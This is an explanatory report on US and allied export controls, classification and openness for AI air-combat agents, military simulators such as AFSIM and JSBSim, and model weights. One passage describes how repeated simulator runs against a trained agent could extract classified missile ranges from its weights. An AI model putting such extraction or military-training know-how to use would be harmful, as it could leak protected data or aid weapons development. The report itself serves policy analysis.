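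The laws of war bind governments, and they apply to an attack whether a person or an agent chose the target. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States hasn't joined but reviews weapons under its own policy. The protocol dates from 1977 and doesn't specify whether a drone whose AI model has new weights counts as a new weapon. If training in a simulator produced new weights every week, each government would have to decide how often to repeat the review.

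## What access is restricted and what is already open

Anyone with a decent computer can download a free flight model and train an air combat agent in it. AFSIM, the US Air Force's standard combat simulator, is much harder to get. A government that wants to slow its rivals has to work out which parts of this technology they couldn't easily build themselves.

### Classification and distribution statements

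Classification protects information whose release would harm national security. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, set three levels: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't normally classify a hobbyist's own flight model.

The Pentagon also restricts unclassified documents and software through six distribution statements, lettered A to F. Statement A allows public release. B limits access to US government agencies, C adds their contractors, D allows only the Pentagon and its contractors, and E allows only the Pentagon. Under F, a named office decides who else may have a copy. None of these statements prevents an outsider from writing similar software independently.

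### Category IX, 0A614 and ML14

Export rules apply even when a private company owns the software. In the United States, an exporter first checks the munitions list, which the State Department administers under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). If the item isn't on it, the exporter checks the Commerce Department's list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Emailing a controlled file abroad is an export, and showing it to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can be one too.

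Category IX of the munitions list covers military training equipment. In the July 2026 text on the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, paragraph (b)(4) controls software and databases that "can be used to model or simulate" battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of listed weapons. Paragraph (b)(1) covers simulators that replicate a crew station, mission system or weapon of a listed item, such as a fighter. Paragraph (b)(5) covers simulators that are classified, contain certain classified software or are "being developed using classified information".

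The words "can be used" make (b)(4) very broad, because it depends on what the software can do, while many other entries cover only items "specially designed" for a military purpose. Read literally, it might include a spreadsheet that estimates how many missiles get past a ship's defences. A note exempts "combat games without item signatures" (a signature is how something appears to a sensor such as radar) if they also leave out controlled tactics. But the note belongs to paragraph (a), on training equipment, while simulators are in paragraph (b), so it isn't clear whether the publisher of a detailed wargame could rely on it.

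Commerce's entry 0A614 covers equipment specially designed "for military training" that Category IX doesn't describe. The eCFR text from August 2026 lists, for example, navigation trainers and flight simulators for some military aircraft that aren't on the munitions list. Exporters need a licence for nearly every country except Canada, unless an exception applies. A 2014 rule from BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, put related software in a companion entry, 0D614. Software directly related to a Category IX item stays under State Department control.

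The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, has its own munitions list. Entry ML14 covers specialised equipment for military training or for simulating military scenarios, and ML21 covers software specially designed for military use to model weapons or operations. ML21 is narrower than Category IX(b)(4) because it depends on the software's intended purpose. The arrangement isn't a treaty, so each member applies the list through its own laws. Russia is a member, but China isn't.

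### Published information and fundamental research

Both US systems exempt public information. Under the EAR, unclassified software is generally exempt once its owner makes it public without restricting further distribution. ITAR's definition of technical data excludes information in the public domain, such as the contents of books and open conferences. It also excludes general scientific principles, so Lockheed's use of soft actor-critic in a dogfight doesn't make the algorithm itself controlled.

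ITAR's exemption is less certain for simulators because it refers to information, while Category IX lists some simulation software as a controlled article in its own right. The State Department has also taken the view that people need permission before they publish controlled data. In 2013 it told a company, Defense Distributed, to take down its plans for 3D-printed guns, and years of lawsuits didn't settle whether such permission is required in general. Posting a controlled simulator online might therefore be an illegal export rather than exempt the simulator from the rules.

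Fundamental research means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. ITAR's exemption for it covers only accredited US institutions of higher learning, while the EAR's isn't limited to universities. Researchers can lose either exemption by accepting limits on publication, such as a sponsor's right to veto a paper. Both exemptions cover the results of research but not the controlled tools used to produce them. A university team that trains an agent on a public flight model and publishes the results is probably exempt, but a team that borrows AFSIM from the Air Force still can't pass the software on.

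### How the rules apply to four items

The rules appear to work out as follows, though only the responsible agencies or a court could settle the doubtful cases:

| Item | Rule that appears to apply | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| JSBSim | None, in its public form | Private additions could be controlled |
| Tunnel | None, in its public form | Some versions simulate military missions |
| AFSIM | Distribution limits and Category IX(b)(4) | Some parts might not be controlled if exported separately |
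| Weights trained on classified threat data | Classification and the munitions list | Whether weights are software, technical data or part of a system |

JSBSim, whose code is public, calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls and the forces on it. These calculations are as useful to an airline as to an air force. The F-16 models that researchers commonly use draw on wind-tunnel results that NASA published in 1979. Publication matters because unpublished data on how a fighter handles would probably count as technical data under Category VIII, which covers military aircraft.

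Tunnel is less clear-cut because Search designed it for combat aircraft, and his version with missile sites is arguably a military scenario. But he released it as open source, so the exemption for public information should cover it. A company that added a real missile's range and radar characteristics to a private copy would probably need a licence to export that copy.

AFSIM fits Category IX(b)(4) well because it models battles and the effects of weapons. But the Air Force owns the code, so it doesn't need export law to refuse someone a copy. Research done in AFSIM can still be public, as RAND's was.

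The weights are the hardest case. They should be classified if they reveal classified information, which they can do even though nobody can read it directly from the numbers. Suppose an agent turns back just before it comes within range of a missile, and an outsider knows only that the range is between 20 and 100 kilometres. The outsider could run the agent in a simulator and check whether it keeps flying at 60 kilometres from the missile, then test 40 if it does or 80 if it turns back. Each test halves the uncertainty, so seven tests would narrow it to about 0.6 kilometres. A real agent would behave less consistently and might keep a safety margin, but it could still reveal a lot.

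If the agent flies an aircraft, Category VIII probably applies as well. Paragraph (h)(8) covers flight control systems that change course without a pilot's input "to minimize risk caused by hostile threats". Paragraph (h)(12) covers control systems for drone swarms, and (h)(20) covers aircraft systems that developers build using classified information. It's unclear whether a file of weights counts as such a system, or as software or technical data related to one. The answer affects which paragraph applies, but the file would probably need a licence in any case. A developer can ask the State Department for a ruling.

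### US controls on model weights since 2025

In January 2025 Commerce created an export-control entry for AI weights, 4E091, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the entry required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to any destination. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less computing than the most powerful published one. Commerce didn't think any existing model met the threshold.

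The entry would hardly have affected specialised combat agents. Each of Lockheed's AlphaDogfight specialists had a network with one hidden layer of 12,288 neurons. With 75 inputs and four controls, a network like that has about a million weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example. If an agent learned from four billion moments of flight, the figure Darcey gave for Falco, and reused each one a thousand times, the total would be:

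6 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10⁹ × 10³ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

The threshold is about four million times higher than this estimate. The estimate excludes the simulator's computing and is based on assumptions about the number of inputs and the amount of reuse, but no plausible change to those assumptions would close the gap. A rule based on computing power can cover large language models but miss an agent that flies a fighter.

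On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). However, it didn't complete the formal repeal. After the GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the decision not to enforce the rule, the law firm Pillsbury warned that it was still legally in effect. Commerce removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The Commerce list therefore no longer has a general entry for AI weights, though the munitions list still applies to military agents.

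Commerce has also acted against individual models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). A later letter exempted some trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved US institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Commerce could presumably try to restrict a language model that plays wargames in the same way, but its claim that access to a model counts as an export is novel, according to the Mondaq article.

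Under the November rule, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

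If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 750 of them would need about ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. One chip could train the example's small agent in about 17 hours, not counting the time spent simulating flights. The limit could slow the training of large language models, but it would do almost nothing to stop a team from training a dogfighting agent.

The rule may also face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but the bill hasn't become law.

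### How much is already open

The Johns Hopkins laboratory built AlphaDogfight's environment by extending a public project that connected JSBSim to a learning interface. The original project handled only one aircraft. The laboratory added support for several F-16s and improved the graphics. Lockheed's team later published a paper describing its network design, rewards and training method. The paper doesn't include the finished agent, but it could save another team a lot of trial and error.

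Swiss researchers, including one from the defence procurement agency armasuisse, have gone further with similar parts. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained agents in their own environment based on JSBSim. Each agent learned three policies (attacking, getting behind an enemy and fleeing) and a commander policy that chose between them. Agents with the commander won 80 per cent of their ten-against-ten fights against enemies that picked among the same three policies at fixed rates. This is good evidence that a small team can train cooperating agents with public tools, but weaker evidence that the agents would beat good pilots, because the enemies didn't adapt their choice of policy to the situation.

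The Swiss team then connected the agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that armed forces use, through an open-source version of the protocol that military simulators use to exchange data. People can now fly with or against the agents from a simulated cockpit. This is a useful step because Gorton and colleagues had identified moving agents into military simulators as one of the field's main difficulties. The team is also working on training agents inside VR-Forces itself, at about ten steps a second.

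Chinese researchers publish in the same field. Pope and colleagues cite two Chinese groups. One group's agent chose from a set of ready-made manoeuvres, while the other's agents chose basic manoeuvres and then adjusted how to fly them. The United States can't withdraw any of this work by imposing restrictions, and a Chinese laboratory doesn't need AFSIM to study how agents learn to dogfight.

### What remains scarce

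The most important thing these open projects lack is validated threat data. A student can give a simulated missile a range of 100 kilometres, but doesn't know whether the real one reaches 80 or 150, or how well its radar resists jamming.

Expert opponents are also hard to find. Lockheed's team developed its agent with help from active fighter pilots, while the Swiss researchers still list feedback from real pilots as future work. Self-play can replace some practice against experts, but it can't show whether a tactic would surprise an experienced human.

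Computing power is scarce mainly for teams that train large language models. Chance and colleagues needed only one rented machine for their commanders.

Flight testing may be the hardest part to copy. Search says that DARPA's ACE programme cost tens of millions of dollars and needed hundreds of experts and years of work on specialised hardware and software. But a team from the Air Force and MIT that joined ACE trained a new kind of network and flew it within six months. Once the aircraft, safety procedures and test staff were in place, a newcomer could use them fairly quickly. A rival with only the published algorithm would still have to assemble all three.

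### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Openness makes it easier to find mistakes. Outsiders could run the CAGE cyber challenge themselves, which allowed Rice and colleagues to discover a penalty missing from its published reward tables. A similar fault in a restricted simulator might last for years, because the few people able to find it might be busy or depend on the owner for contracts.

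Open tools also bring in recruits. Search wants more machine learning researchers to work with realistic simulated aircraft. A graduate student who has already trained an F-16 agent at home will probably be useful to an air force sooner than one who has to wait for a clearance. Allies benefit too. Gorton and colleagues, who work for Norway's defence research establishment, recommend common standards and more collaboration. Collaboration is much easier if partners can exchange code without a licence for each version.

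Restriction can still delay a rival. If the rival would need three years to build a comparable simulator, withholding a copy could set it back by up to three years, and even one year may matter during an arms race. Publications that seem harmless separately can also be useful in combination. For example, a flight model, a set of rewards and a list of common training failures might together save a rival months of work. But the delay is short if the rival already has a good simulator, and restriction also slows small research teams and critics at home.

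Armed groups are a weaker reason to restrict fighter jet simulators, because they don't have fighter jets. Small drones are a more realistic concern, but free drone simulators such as AirSim are already available. Cyber agents need only a computer and a network connection, so keeping the weights of a capable one from criminals could prevent real harm, even though the same agent would help defenders.

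### Which layer is worth restricting

Threat data are the part of a military simulator most worth protecting. China knows the range of its own missiles but not what American intelligence thinks it is. Suppose the American database lists a missile's range as 150 kilometres when it is actually 200. A Chinese commander who saw the database would learn that American AI agents treat distances between 150 and 200 kilometres as safe, although he can hit them there. The data may also reveal how the United States got its estimate. A leak of data on American weapons would help a rival plan against them.

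Weights trained on those data deserve similar protection. They can reveal some of the data, and anyone who has them can fight the agent thousands of times in a simulator to find its weaknesses. During training, few people need a copy, so access is fairly easy to limit. Limiting access gets harder once the agent is installed on a thousand drones, because an enemy can recover one that crashes. Export law can't prevent that, so engineers would have to encrypt the weights on each aircraft and be ready to retrain the agent if an enemy captured one.

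Controlling the weights of general language models is harder to justify where similar models are already public. National Law Review notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026, and that US government evaluators judged it comparable to an American model about six months older. A foreign military can download such a model and prompt it to play a wargame even if the US restricts American weights. Controls could still help where the best closed model is clearly more dangerous than the open ones. The US Commerce Department seems to have thought this was true of Mythos's cyber skills.

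Restricting simulator code probably does less good, relative to its drawbacks, than restricting any other layer. A public version of AFSIM with invented weapons would let universities look for faults that agents could exploit, while the Air Force kept the real databases to itself. The main objection is that the code may reveal how the United States models jamming or plans its attacks, and separating those parts from the rest could be slow and expensive. The Air Force could start by releasing the code for terrain, movement and the learning interface, which reveals the least, and keep the code that models real sensors and weapons restricted.
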